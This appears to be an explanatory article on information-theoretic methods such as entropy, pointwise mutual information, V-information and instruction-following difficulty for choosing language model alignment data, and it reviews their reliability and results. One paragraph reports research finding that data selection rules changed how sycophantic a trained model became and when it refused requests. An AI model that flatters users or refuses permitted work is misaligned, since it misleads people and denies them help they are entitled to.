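# Information-theoretic scores for selecting language model alignment data

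## What is being selected, and what do entropy and mutual information measure?

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A model trained only on this task writes fluently but often gives useless answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) observe in *Speech and Language Processing* that there are limits to what one can expect from such a model. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of examples, called alignment data, to make it follow instructions and behave as people want. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of these examples, but they vary widely in quality, and a developer would like to train only on the good ones. One family of methods for finding them uses measures from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

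### The examples on offer

Some alignment data are instruction–response pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the response when given the instruction. Selection here means choosing which pairs to keep.

Other alignment data are preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses and a verdict on which is better. In the usual arrangement, which Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, describe, a language model writes both responses and human labellers (or some other judge) pick one. The standard statistical account of such verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model,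 by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. Only the gap between the two responses matters, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. Xiao and colleagues report that this happens.

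Preference data raise two selection problems. If the labels already exist, a developer may prune the set by dropping pairs whose labels are doubtful or from which the model would learn little more. If only the prompts and responses exist, the developer has to choose which pairs people should label, because labellers' time is scarce. Only a score for pruning can use the labels, since a score for choosing what to label is computed before they exist.

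### Choosing within a budget

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, state the problem for SFT in a form that fits the other tasks as well. Take a pool $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ and a budget $m$. A selection strategy $\pi$ picks a subset $S_\pi^{(m)}$ of size $m$, a model trains on it, and $Q$ is how well that model then performs. The best strategy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\, Q\big(S_\pi^{(m)}\big).$$

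In their experiments, the larger pool held about 300,000 conversations and instructions, the budget was 6,000, and $Q$ was the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) instead defines $Q$ as the number of questions in a given test set that the trained model answers correctly. The choice of $Q$ can change which subset is best, since the subset that gives the highest MT-Bench score may not give the most correct answers on the test set.

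The budget also needs a unit. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) argues against measuring it in examples, because they vary so much in length and in the compute they require. Training on six thousand essays takes far more compute than training on six thousand one-line answers. A budget in tokens is closer to what the developer pays.

Nobody can solve this problem by trying the candidates. The number of ways to pick 6,000 examples from 300,000 has more than 12,000 digits, and testing any one of them takes a full round of training and evaluation. (*RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) treats it, accordingly, as a budget-constrained problem in combinatorial optimisation.) So practitioners fall back on a score that they can compute without training on each subset. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a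 survey of the field, divide every method into a function $q$ that scores each example and a rule that turns scores into a subset. The simplest rule takes the highest scores until the budget runs out. Of all the subsets $A$ that hold $m$ examples, it therefore picks the one with the largest total score,

$$\text{total}(A) = \sum_{x\in A} q(x).$$

Another rule draws examples at random with probabilities proportional to their scores.

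An example's value depends on what else is in the subset, but the sum in that formula assumes it doesn't. Near-copies of a high-scoring example also score well, so the top of the list fills up with repeats. *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit* (2024) found such duplication among top-scoring examples and chose the subset jointly instead.

A score also doesn't determine which part of the ranking to select. *PPL-Factory* (2026), a selector built on perplexity (defined below), keeps the easier examples when the budget is a large share of the pool and moves to the middle of the range as the budget shrinks. For very small budgets, it picks partly at random within that middle band to avoid a narrow subset.

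### The usual alternatives

An information-theoretic score is worth using only if it improves on other ways of selecting data. Random selection requires no scoring and keeps the subset representative of the pool. Selecting the longest responses takes very little computation, and Liu and colleagues found that longer responses were associated with better performance after training, though the effect was small when the pool was already good.

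Ratings by another language model cost more. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate examples directly, but could afford this for only 50,000 examples from each pool. ChatGPT also tended to give most examples similar scores when it saw them one at a time. They therefore showed it six variants of one example together, had it rank and score them, and trained a smaller model on those scores to rate everything else.

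Gradient influence comes closest to the quantity one actually cares about. A gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the loss on an example changes fastest. If a plain training step on example $z$ has learning rate $\eta$, the loss on a target example $z'$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z';\theta),\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta)\rangle,$$

so a training example helps when its gradient points the same way as the target's. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, built a selection method on this approximation. They first fine-tune a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, then compute a gradient for each candidate at several checkpoints and compress it to 8,192 numbers. The method keeps the 5% of candidates that best match a handful of target examples. In their own tests, on a pool of about 270,000 examples and three benchmarks, training on that 5%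 often beat training on everything. The price is a gradient for every candidate, where a score based on probabilities needs only a reading of the model's predictions, and the developer must also have target examples in hand.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The definitions behind the information scores go back to 1948, when Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how to measure the uncertainty in a choice among possible messages. Start with one outcome $y$ to which a model gives probability $p(y)$. Its surprisal is

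$$s(y) = -\log p(y).$$

The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a certain outcome has a surprisal of zero.

Entropy is the surprisal one should expect before the outcome is known:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest requirements: continuity, growth with the number of equally likely options, and consistency when one choice breaks down into two successive ones. (He added that the theorem only lends the definition some plausibility, and that the real justification lies in what follows from it.)

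Entropy can be computed before a pair is labelled, while surprisal depends on the label, though people who select data often blur the two. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 probability that a labeller will prefer response A to response B. The entropy of that prediction is about 0.47 bits. If the labeller then picks A, the surprisal is 0.15 bits, and if the labeller picks B, it is 3.3 bits. A surprisal of 3.3 bits may mean that the labeller slipped, or that the model was wrong and has something to learn, and one can't tell which from the surprisal alone.

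Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. If responses really occur with probabilities $p$ and a model predicts them with probabilities $q$, the model's expected surprisal is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y),$$

which is never less than $H(p)$ and equals it only when the predictions are exactly right. Nobody knows $p$ for human language, so training works with the responses in the dataset. For a response of $T$ tokens to an instruction $x$, the total surprisal is

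$$L(y|x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Dividing this sum by $T$ gives the cross-entropy loss per token, which SFT minimises. The model conditions on the instruction's tokens, but the sum does not include them. Perplexity is the exponential of the same average, $\exp(L/T)$ with $L$ in nats. An average of 2.08 nats (3 bits) per token gives a perplexity of 8, the value for a model that chooses among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

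Dividing by $T$ changes which examples rank highest. Total surprisal grows with length, so ranking by totals favours long responses, while ranking by averages can favour short ones. Liu and colleagues found that the examples with the highest perplexity mostly had very short responses, and that training on them gave a worse model than training on a random sample. Xia and colleagues found the same problem with gradients. Gradients averaged over tokens are larger for short responses, so the unadjusted influence formula selected those and performed markedly worse. LESS therefore compares only the directions of the gradients.

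### Mutual information

Surprisal by itself does not separate a response that is hard to predict from one that has little to do with its instruction. For that one has to compare two predictions, with the instruction and without it. Write $H(Y|X)$ for the average entropy of the response once the instruction is known. Mutual information is the reduction,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

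The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ cannot be negative, because Shannon showed that knowing $X$ never raises the uncertainty about $Y$ on average. It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Mutual information is an average over all possible pairs, and a selector has to score one pair at a time. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes the comparison for a single instruction $x$ and response $y$:

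$$\text{PMI}(x;y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)} = s(y) - s(y|x).$$

Suppose a model assigns a response a probability of 0.02 without an instruction and 0.16 with the right one. The instruction makes the response eight times as probable, so the surprisal falls from 5.64 bits to 2.64 and the PMI is $\log_2(0.16/0.02) = \log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the two probabilities were swapped, the PMI would be −3 bits, which might happen when a dataset pairs a response with the wrong instruction.

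A response of a few hundred tokens has an extremely small probability, so in practice one adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These probabilities depend on the model, so another model will give a different PMI for the same pair. V-information, a later variant, includes this dependence in its definition. Mutual information also serves as a training objective. Xiao and colleagues' InfoPO trains a model to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between responses and preference verdicts, but does not determine which pairs belong in the dataset.

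### Three things called information

Papers on data selection use "information" to mean at least three quantities, so readers can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

PMI measures how much information an example's instruction carries about its response, and it does not depend on the other examples in the pool.

A selector may instead want the information that an example adds to the subset chosen so far. If the pool contains the 3-bit example above twice, the scores add up to 6 bits, but the second copy adds nothing new. Shannon's identity $H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A)$ has the structure needed to capture this. The joint uncertainty of $A$ and $B$ is the uncertainty of $A$ plus the uncertainty that remains about $B$ once $A$ is known, which is zero for an exact copy. Because this remainder depends on what is already in the subset, no fixed score per example can express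 it.

Data also carry information about a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Fisher information is one measure of it). This information can differ greatly from entropy. If we already know that a coin is fair, each toss has one bit of entropy but gives us no information about the coin's bias. Similarly, responses to instructions to name a random number stay unpredictable however many of them the model trains on.

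The three can disagree about a single example. An instruction to copy out a given sentence has very high PMI with its response, because the instruction contains the response. But a pretrained model that already copies accurately has almost nothing to learn from the example, and fifty such examples add hardly more to a subset than one does.

None of the three quantities measures whether a response is true or good. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. In his introduction to Shannon's theory, excerpted in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver wrote that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can therefore be equal in information. Noise increases the measured information, and Weaver called the increase spurious. A high PMI doesn't show that an answer is correct either. If a question about the capital of Australia raises the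 probability of the answer "Sydney" from 0.001 to 0.25, the PMI is nearly 8 bits even though the answer is wrong. Qin and colleagues include correctness in their definition of response quality, and checking it requires a judge or a reference answer.

A selection rule can also change behaviour that its score does not measure. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) compared rules that pick SFT examples during training and found that they changed how verbose and sycophantic the trained model was, and when it refused requests. These shifts were smaller at larger token budgets, because the subset resembled the pool more closely, but differences between the rules remained. Using explicit constraints on topic, style and refusals alongside the score removed part of the drift and kept most of the task gains.

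## How is the information in one training example estimated?

A pool of 300,000 instruction–response pairs typically contains each response once, so counting how often a response follows its instruction can't estimate its true probability. Every score in use therefore relies on a model's probabilities. The argument for V-information is that this dependence on the model would be worth keeping even if the true probabilities were known, so it is more than an approximation error that better models will shrink.

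### Information that a model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to argue that Shannon mutual information suits machine learning badly, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone encrypts every instruction in a dataset. The mutual information between instruction and response does not change, because the encrypted text still determines the original. But a model fine-tuned on the encrypted version would learn almost nothing about how to answer. On this argument, even a perfect estimate of mutual information would not distinguish a readable dataset from an encrypted one.

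Their replacement limits the observer to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictive models, for instance every model that one can reach by fine-tuning a given network. Each member $f$ takes either an input $x$ or an empty input $\varnothing$ and returns a probability distribution over outputs, in which $f[x](y)$ is the probability of $y$. The entropy of $Y$ for this family is the lowest expected surprisal that its members can reach (or approach) without the input, and the conditional entropy is the lowest they can reach with it:

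$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

V-information is the difference between them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X).$$

The family also has to satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. Whatever distribution a member can output, the family must contain a member that outputs that same distribution for every input and for the empty one. In other words, a model may always ignore its input. Without this condition, an input could force the family into worse predictions, and a useless input would appear to carry negative information. With it, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Many existing models meet the condition, often because setting some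 weights to zero makes them ignore the input. (*Conditional probing* (2021) restates the condition without a special empty input, which becomes cumbersome when there are several inputs to ignore.)

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller family, they differ in ways that matter for training data. Processing an input, for example by decrypting it, can raise its V-information about the output but never its Shannon information. V-information also depends on direction, since a model may predict responses from instructions easily but predict instructions from responses poorly.

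### From a dataset to a single example

V-information is an average over a whole distribution of examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, derived from it a score for one example, pointwise V-information (PVI):

$$\text{PVI}(x\to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

Here $g'$ is the family's best predictor with the input and $g$ its best predictor without. The formula has the same form as PMI, with two fitted models in place of the true probabilities. To compute it:

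1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the inputs and outputs of a training set. This gives $g'$.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same outputs, with an empty string in place of every input. This gives $g$, which learns only how common each output is.
3. For each example in a held-out set, take the log-probability that each model gives to the actual output, and subtract.

The average over the held-out set estimates the V-information. The cost is two fine-tuning runs, plus two predictions per example.

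For a preference pair, the input is a prompt with two responses in random order, and the output is the labeller's verdict. A model without the input can only give each verdict a probability of 0.5. If the model given the pair assigns 0.9 to the recorded verdict, the PVI is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, about +0.85 bits. If it assigns 0.2, the PVI is $\log_2(0.2/0.5)$, about −1.32 bits. The PVI of a pair cannot exceed 1 bit, since no probability exceeds 1, but it has no lower limit. For example, a probability of 0.01 gives a PVI of about −5.64 bits.

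In this case the no-input term is the same for every pair, so PVI is one bit minus the surprisal of the label, and the two rank the pairs identically. The subtraction adds a natural zero. A negative PVI means that the model predicts a different label from the labeller's, so PVI can also be used to filter preference data. The sign is less informative when some labels are more common than others. If the no-input model gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and the model that sees the input gives it 0.55, the PVI is −0.13 bits, yet with two labels the second model still predicts correctly. In general, a negative value shows only that the model would have done better to ignore the input, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

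In an instruction–response pair, the output is free text instead of one of a few labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues left open-ended generation to future work because a text generator provides no explicit distribution over all the outputs it could produce. But scoring a given response requires only the probability of that response, which a language model supplies token by token. McAllester and Stratos (2018) had already estimated the information between pairs of texts this way in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The calculation can therefore be applied to alignment data, but most of the evidence about PVI's reliability comes from classification.

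### How repeatable are the scores?

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four fairly small models (BERT-base, DistilBERT, BART-base and the smallest GPT-2) and compared their scores for the same examples. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the scores from any two models had a correlation above 0.80. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. They attribute the lower correlations to CoLA having less usable information, so that noise makes up more of each score. If a dataset had no usable information, one would expect two models' scores to be unrelated. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so preference data may be closer to CoLA than to SNLI in this respect.

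Retraining BERT on SNLI with different random seeds produced scores that correlated at about 0.88 between runs. Scores also changed little during training. Those from any two of the first five passes over the data correlated above 0.80, though scores from the tenth pass correlated with those from the first at only about 0.75.

Some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels. One SNLI example, with a PVI of −7.9 bits, pairs a sentence about a woman laughing with "The woman is not laughing" and is labeled as if the second followed from the first. Another example, at −8.7 bits, pairs women enjoying table tennis with women playing ping pong, and the same label is correct. The model apparently had not learned that the two names refer to the same game. A very low PVI is therefore a good reason to have someone check an example, but deleting such examples automatically would also remove correct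 ones that the model could learn from.

### Cheaper estimates

Fine-tuning a large model twice just to score data is expensive. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replaced the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to a single unmodified one. The first prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the input to be scored. The second has the same labels with all the inputs blanked out. In-context PVI is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct label after each prompt. (Lu and colleagues numbered the labels so that each would be a single token.)

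The scores depend on which solved examples go into the prompt. Across seven datasets and models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, scores from different sets of solved examples had an average correlation of 0.55 and a median of 0.71, with 23% of correlations below 0.3. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call the estimates quite stable, partly because an analysis of variance found no significant difference between the sets. But that test compares average scores, and two sets can have the same average while ranking the examples quite differently. The correlations are therefore better evidence of whether the scores are stable enough for selection, and that evidence is mixed.

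Scores from most models under 7 billion parameters correlated negatively with agreement among human annotators, though one would expect examples on which people agree to be easier. With the 175-billion-parameter model, the correlation on the first 500 test examples of MultiNLI (a dataset similar to SNLI that covers several genres) was 0.22, about the same as for ordinary PVI from a fine-tuned BERT. On SNLI it was 0.17, compared with 0.37 for BERT. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the original method for models small enough to fine-tune easily.

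A method that needs even less computation drops the solved examples and computes the PMI from the unmodified model's probabilities with and without the instruction. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) starts from the same two losses but divides one by the other instead of subtracting. The unmodified model hasn't learned what responses in this pool usually look like. Without an instruction, a pretrained model may expect any kind of text, so almost any instruction will raise the probability of a response that opens like a helpful assistant's. Part of the gain then comes from the cue that the text is an answer, rather than from what the instruction asked. In ordinary PVI, the no-input model has already learned the format, so the subtraction removes that part of the gain.

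Developers can also save money by scoring the pool with a small proxy model and training a larger one on the result. V-information is defined relative to a model, so the proxy's scores measure the information the proxy can use, which may differ from what the larger model can use. The high correlations on SNLI came from models of similar size. Lu and colleagues found good agreement between models with similar architectures and training data, but much less between, for example, the smallest GPT-2 and a 13-billion-parameter model. A smaller model related to the target is therefore probably a better proxy than an unrelated one. Before relying on a proxy, developers can check it with little compute by scoring a few hundred examples with both models and comparing the two orderings.

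### Errors that reorder the examples

Most selection rules use a score to rank the pool, so an error does harm when it moves some examples more than others.

One reason to score only held-out examples is that a model can memorise wrong labels in its training data, which raises their scores. A held-out model might give a wrong label a probability of 0.2, while a model that has memorised the label gives it 0.95. With a no-input probability of 0.5, the PVI rises from −1.32 bits to +0.93, and the mistake moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Overfitting also distorts held-out scores. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on SNLI for ten passes, the V-information on the test set ended at its lowest point although test accuracy had barely declined, because the models gave the right answers lower probabilities well before they began to get them wrong. A developer who wants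 scores for an entire pool can split it into parts and score each part with models trained on the others, but this takes more fine-tuning runs.

For free text, length matters here as it does for surprisal, because summing the gain in log-probability over a response's tokens can give the opposite ranking from averaging it. McAllester and Stratos estimated that two news articles on related topics share about 120 bits, while an English sentence and its German translation share about 55. The articles rank higher by the sum. But the articles in their training data averaged nearly 300 words and the sentences about 20, so the translations rank higher per word, with roughly 2.7 bits compared with 0.4 for the articles.

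Both figures are valid. The sum is the information in the usual sense, and the average is a rate. The rate will tend to fall in long responses because the no-input model is also given the earlier part of the response. By the second paragraph, that earlier text already indicates the topic, so the instruction adds less information.

One way to choose between the sum and the average is by the unit of the budget. If the budget is a number of examples, picking those with the highest sums collects the most bits. For a budget of response tokens, picking the highest averages does, except that a few tokens may be left unused at the end. Whether the subset with the most bits also trains the best model is a separate, empirical question. Preference labels avoid the problem because each is a single outcome.

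PVI also depends on the rest of the dataset, because both models learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that "That was great!" with the label "positive" could come from a set of restaurant reviews or a set of film reviews, and should be expected to have a different PVI in each. This makes scores hard to compare between groups in a mixed pool. Lin, Papangelis and colleagues (2023), in *Selective In-Context Data Augmentation for Intent Detection using Pointwise V-Information*, studied a classifier that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, and found that some kinds had much higher scores than others. The classifier reached 87.4% accuracy when they filtered machine-written training examples by a single cut-off, and 88.6% when they used a separate cut-off for each kind of request. Scores probably vary at least as much in an alignment pool that mixes arithmetic, code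 and small talk, so a single cut-off could remove most of one category. Scores also become outdated after a developer discards a large part of the pool, because models trained on the remaining examples would score them differently.

### Limits on the absolute value

Estimating a large amount of mutual information from samples runs into a mathematical limit, which McAllester and Stratos proved. Consider any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is, with 99% confidence and whatever the underlying distribution, no greater than the true mutual information. For $N \geq 50$, that number will be at most

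$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with a probability of at least 96%. For 300,000 pairs, this comes to about 30 nats, or 44 bits. No method of this kind could confirm the 120 bits between related articles from a sample of that size.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. If a language had many times $N^2$ equally likely texts, $N$ random draws would probably include no repeats, as if it had infinitely many. A method that must be right in both cases can't rule out the smaller language, so it can't guarantee an entropy higher than that language's, which is only a little more than $2\ln N$. The same limit applies to mutual information, which never exceeds entropy.

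McAllester and Stratos therefore recommend giving up the guarantee. They fit one model to predict a text on its own and another to predict it from its paired text, then subtract the second loss from the first. Averaging PVI over a dataset is the same calculation. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate can still be close. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while the best of six other estimators reached 62.0. For randomly shuffled text pairs, which should share no information, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

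Xu and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for V-information. If the family of models is simple enough and its log-probabilities are bounded, the error of an estimate from $N$ samples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The two theorems are compatible because V-information measures only what models in the chosen family can extract, not what a better model could. McAllester and Stratos point out that a lower bound on Shannon entropy amounts to a proof that no far better predictor exists, which is impossible to obtain from a sample of feasible size. The bound for V-information loosens as the family becomes more flexible, so it may guarantee little for a large neural network.

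A developer can still rank examples by their scores. Taking the top 6,000 doesn't require a certified total, and an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. For preference labels in random order, a poor no-input model doesn't affect the ranking if it gives both verdicts the same probability, because its term is then constant. With free text, the term varies between responses, so errors in it do affect the ranking. The absolute scores matter when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as dropping everything below zero, or compares the information in two datasets.

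### Which end of the ranking to keep

Even an accurate ranking doesn't determine which part of it to train on. Two studies have used PVI to select training data for classifiers, but they chose examples from opposite ends of the ranking. Neither study selected alignment data.

Lin and colleagues kept the examples with high PVI. They started with ten real messages for each kind of banking request and had a language model write more. The classifier reached 86.1% accuracy when trained on the real messages alone, but 84.2% with all the machine-written ones added. Accuracy was 88.6% with only the machine-written messages that scored above the cut-off for their kind of request, and 76.5% with only those below the cut-off. Among the examples they checked by hand, low-scoring messages usually did not match the request they were supposed to express. The scorer had trained only on the real messages,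 so the memorisation problem did not arise.

Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, dropped the examples with the highest PVI because they reasoned that a model gains little from more easy cases. They tested this on three Chinese datasets similar to SNLI. Their abstract reports that removing 10% to 30% of the data lowered accuracy by at most 0.76%, but in their detailed results, accuracy on OCNLI fell from 69.6% to 62.6% when they removed the easiest 30%. Removing easy examples was also no better than removing examples at random, and the comparison became less favourable as they removed more. The scores may also be unreliable because the model that produced them was fine-tuned on the same examples, so an example with a memorised wrong label could look easy.

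In both studies, the classifiers trained mainly on low-PVI examples did badly. Chen and Zhou's classifier, trained on only the hardest 10% of OCNLI, was right 23% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three roughly equally common answers. Difficulty alone can hardly explain a result below chance. Wrong labels might explain it, and so might correct examples that are exceptions to the usual patterns, since a model trained only on exceptions will learn the reverse of those patterns.

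## Should examples be chosen by how much the instruction helps predict the response?

The two classifier studies disagreed about which end of the ranking to keep, but instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score for instruction–response pairs, has a definite rule. Among the pairs whose instruction helps a model predict the response at all, it keeps those where the instruction helps least. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed the score in *From Quantity to Quality*, on the theory that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and mainly has to learn to follow instructions. If an instruction barely raises the probability of its response, they reason, the model can't yet follow that instruction well, so it can learn from the pair.

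### The procedure

The method needs no outside judge, because the model that will later train on the data also scores it:

1. Represent each instruction by the average of the model's internal vectors for its tokens, and use these averages to sort the instructions into 100 clusters.
2. Take ten pairs from each cluster and train the model on these 1,000 pairs for a single pass, which gives it a basic ability to follow instructions.
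3. With this briefly trained model, measure the loss on every response in the pool twice, once with its instruction and once without.
4. Divide the first loss by the second.
5. Drop every pair with a ratio above 1. There the instruction made the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together.
6. From the remaining pairs, take those with the highest ratios until the budget runs out, and train the original model on them.

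The brief training in step 2 is inconvenient in practice, so Li and colleagues tested how much of it the method needs. Scores from the untrained model gave the weakest results, but training on the 10% of pairs it ranked highest still beat training on the whole pool. Training the scoring model on 100 pairs hardly helped, while 300 gave a clear gain and more added nothing. Whether the 1,000 pairs were diverse, difficult or random also made little difference.

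IFD uses the same model to predict the response with and without the instruction, whereas PVI uses a separate model for each. Some of the help that IFD measures may therefore come only from the instruction signaling that an answer should follow.

### How IFD relates to mutual information

Write $L(y|x)$ and $L(y)$ for the total surprisal of a response with and without its instruction, in nats. Their difference is the PMI of the pair under the scoring model. The original ratio is therefore

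$$\text{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L(y|x)}{L(y)} = 1 - \frac{\text{PMI}(x;y)}{L(y)},$$

the share of the response's surprisal that remains once the model has seen the instruction. Later papers divide perplexities instead of losses. For a response of $T$ tokens this gives

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{ppl}} = \frac{\exp(L(y|x)/T)}{\exp(L(y)/T)} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{PMI}(x;y)}{T}\right).$$

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) writes the score in nearly this form, as the exponential of minus the average gain in log-probability per token. Either ratio is below 1 exactly when the PMI is positive. In the perplexity form, selecting the examples with the highest ratios below 1 therefore means selecting those with the lowest positive PMI per token. The examples the method calls difficult are thus those whose instructions give little information per token about the response.

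The two forms can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose the loss per token falls from 2.0 to 1.6 for one response and from 4.0 to 3.4 for another when the instruction is added. The loss ratios are 0.80 and 0.85, so the original method ranks the second response higher. The perplexity ratios are about 0.67 and 0.55, so the later method ranks the first higher. The loss ratio depends on the fall in loss relative to the starting loss, while the perplexity ratio depends only on the size of the fall. Papers call both IFD, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

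Response length also affects the perplexity ratio. If an instruction provides 30 nats of information about a 20-token response, the gain is 1.5 nats per token and the ratio is 0.22. If the response has 300 tokens, the same 30 nats give a gain of 0.1 nats per token and a ratio of 0.90. A selector that takes the highest ratios will keep the long response and drop the short one, although the instruction is equally informative about both.

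### The original results

Li and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, on all of Alpaca, a pool of about 52,000 pairs that an earlier OpenAI model wrote. They trained another copy on the 5% of those pairs with the highest IFD. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the model trained on 5% scored 34.74 and the one trained on the full set scored 26.46. Three people also compared the two models' answers to 100 instructions, and by majority vote the model trained on 5% won 49 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 26. It did worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, scoring 36.51 against 41.73.

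They also tried other ways of choosing the same number of pairs, with ChatGPT as the judge. Random subsets and subsets chosen only for diversity did a little worse than the full pool. Pairs with the highest loss given the instruction did much worse, so dividing by the second loss matters. Pairs with the lowest IFD did worst of all.

A second pool, WizardLM, contains more complex instructions. The model trained on its top 10% only about matched the model trained on the full pool, scoring 61.44 against 61.99 on AlpacaEval. The human judges gave the 10% model 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a margin that chance would often produce.

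The benchmark gain on Alpaca looks doubtful. The average over four standard benchmarks rose from 50.21 with the full pool to 52.06 with the selected 5%, but it would have fallen without a jump of 11 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Pay More Attention to the Robustness of Prompt for Instruction Data Mining*, repeated the comparison with the same base model and pool but different evaluation software. Their average was 50.25 with the full pool but only 46.84 with the top 5% by IFD. The two papers' figures for the IFD model differ by 17 points on ARC and by less than 3 on each of the other benchmarks. When Li and colleagues moved to the newer LLaMA2-7B, the gain on ARC was less than 4 points. The preference for the model's answers in conversation is better supported than any gain in its knowledge.

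### What a high ratio can mean

A high ratio shows only that the instruction changed the prediction little, and a hard instruction is one of several possible reasons. The response may be a poor match for the instruction. It may also be so predictable that the instruction had nothing to add. These invented losses per token illustrate the three cases:

| Case | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
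|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard instruction, good response | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Response to a different question | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Stock reply | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The mismatched pair passes the cut-off at 1 because even the wrong instruction signals that an answer will follow. It then ranks above the good pair under both versions of the score. The rule treats a pair with slightly negative PMI as broken but one with slightly positive PMI as among the best in the pool, so a small error in the estimate can move an example from one group to the other.

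The stock reply is a particular problem for the perplexity version. Loss can't fall below zero, so the ratio can't fall below $1/\text{PPL}(y)$, where $\text{PPL}(y)$ is the response's perplexity without the instruction. That minimum is 0.61 when the loss without the instruction is 0.5, and 0.90 when it is 0.1. A response that is easy to predict without the instruction therefore gets a high score however well it fits the instruction. The loss ratio has no such minimum.

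The examples that the original method picked from Alpaca are mostly open-ended. Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and noun from each instruction. The most common pairs were "write story" (119 times) and "generate story" (98) in the top 5%, and "rewrite sentence" (155) and "edit sentence" (89) in the bottom 5%. They take this as evidence that the score selects tasks that require creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to edit a sentence contains most of the response, while a request for a story leaves nearly all of it open, so the PMI per token would differ even if the model were equally good at both tasks. Stories are also longer than edited sentences.

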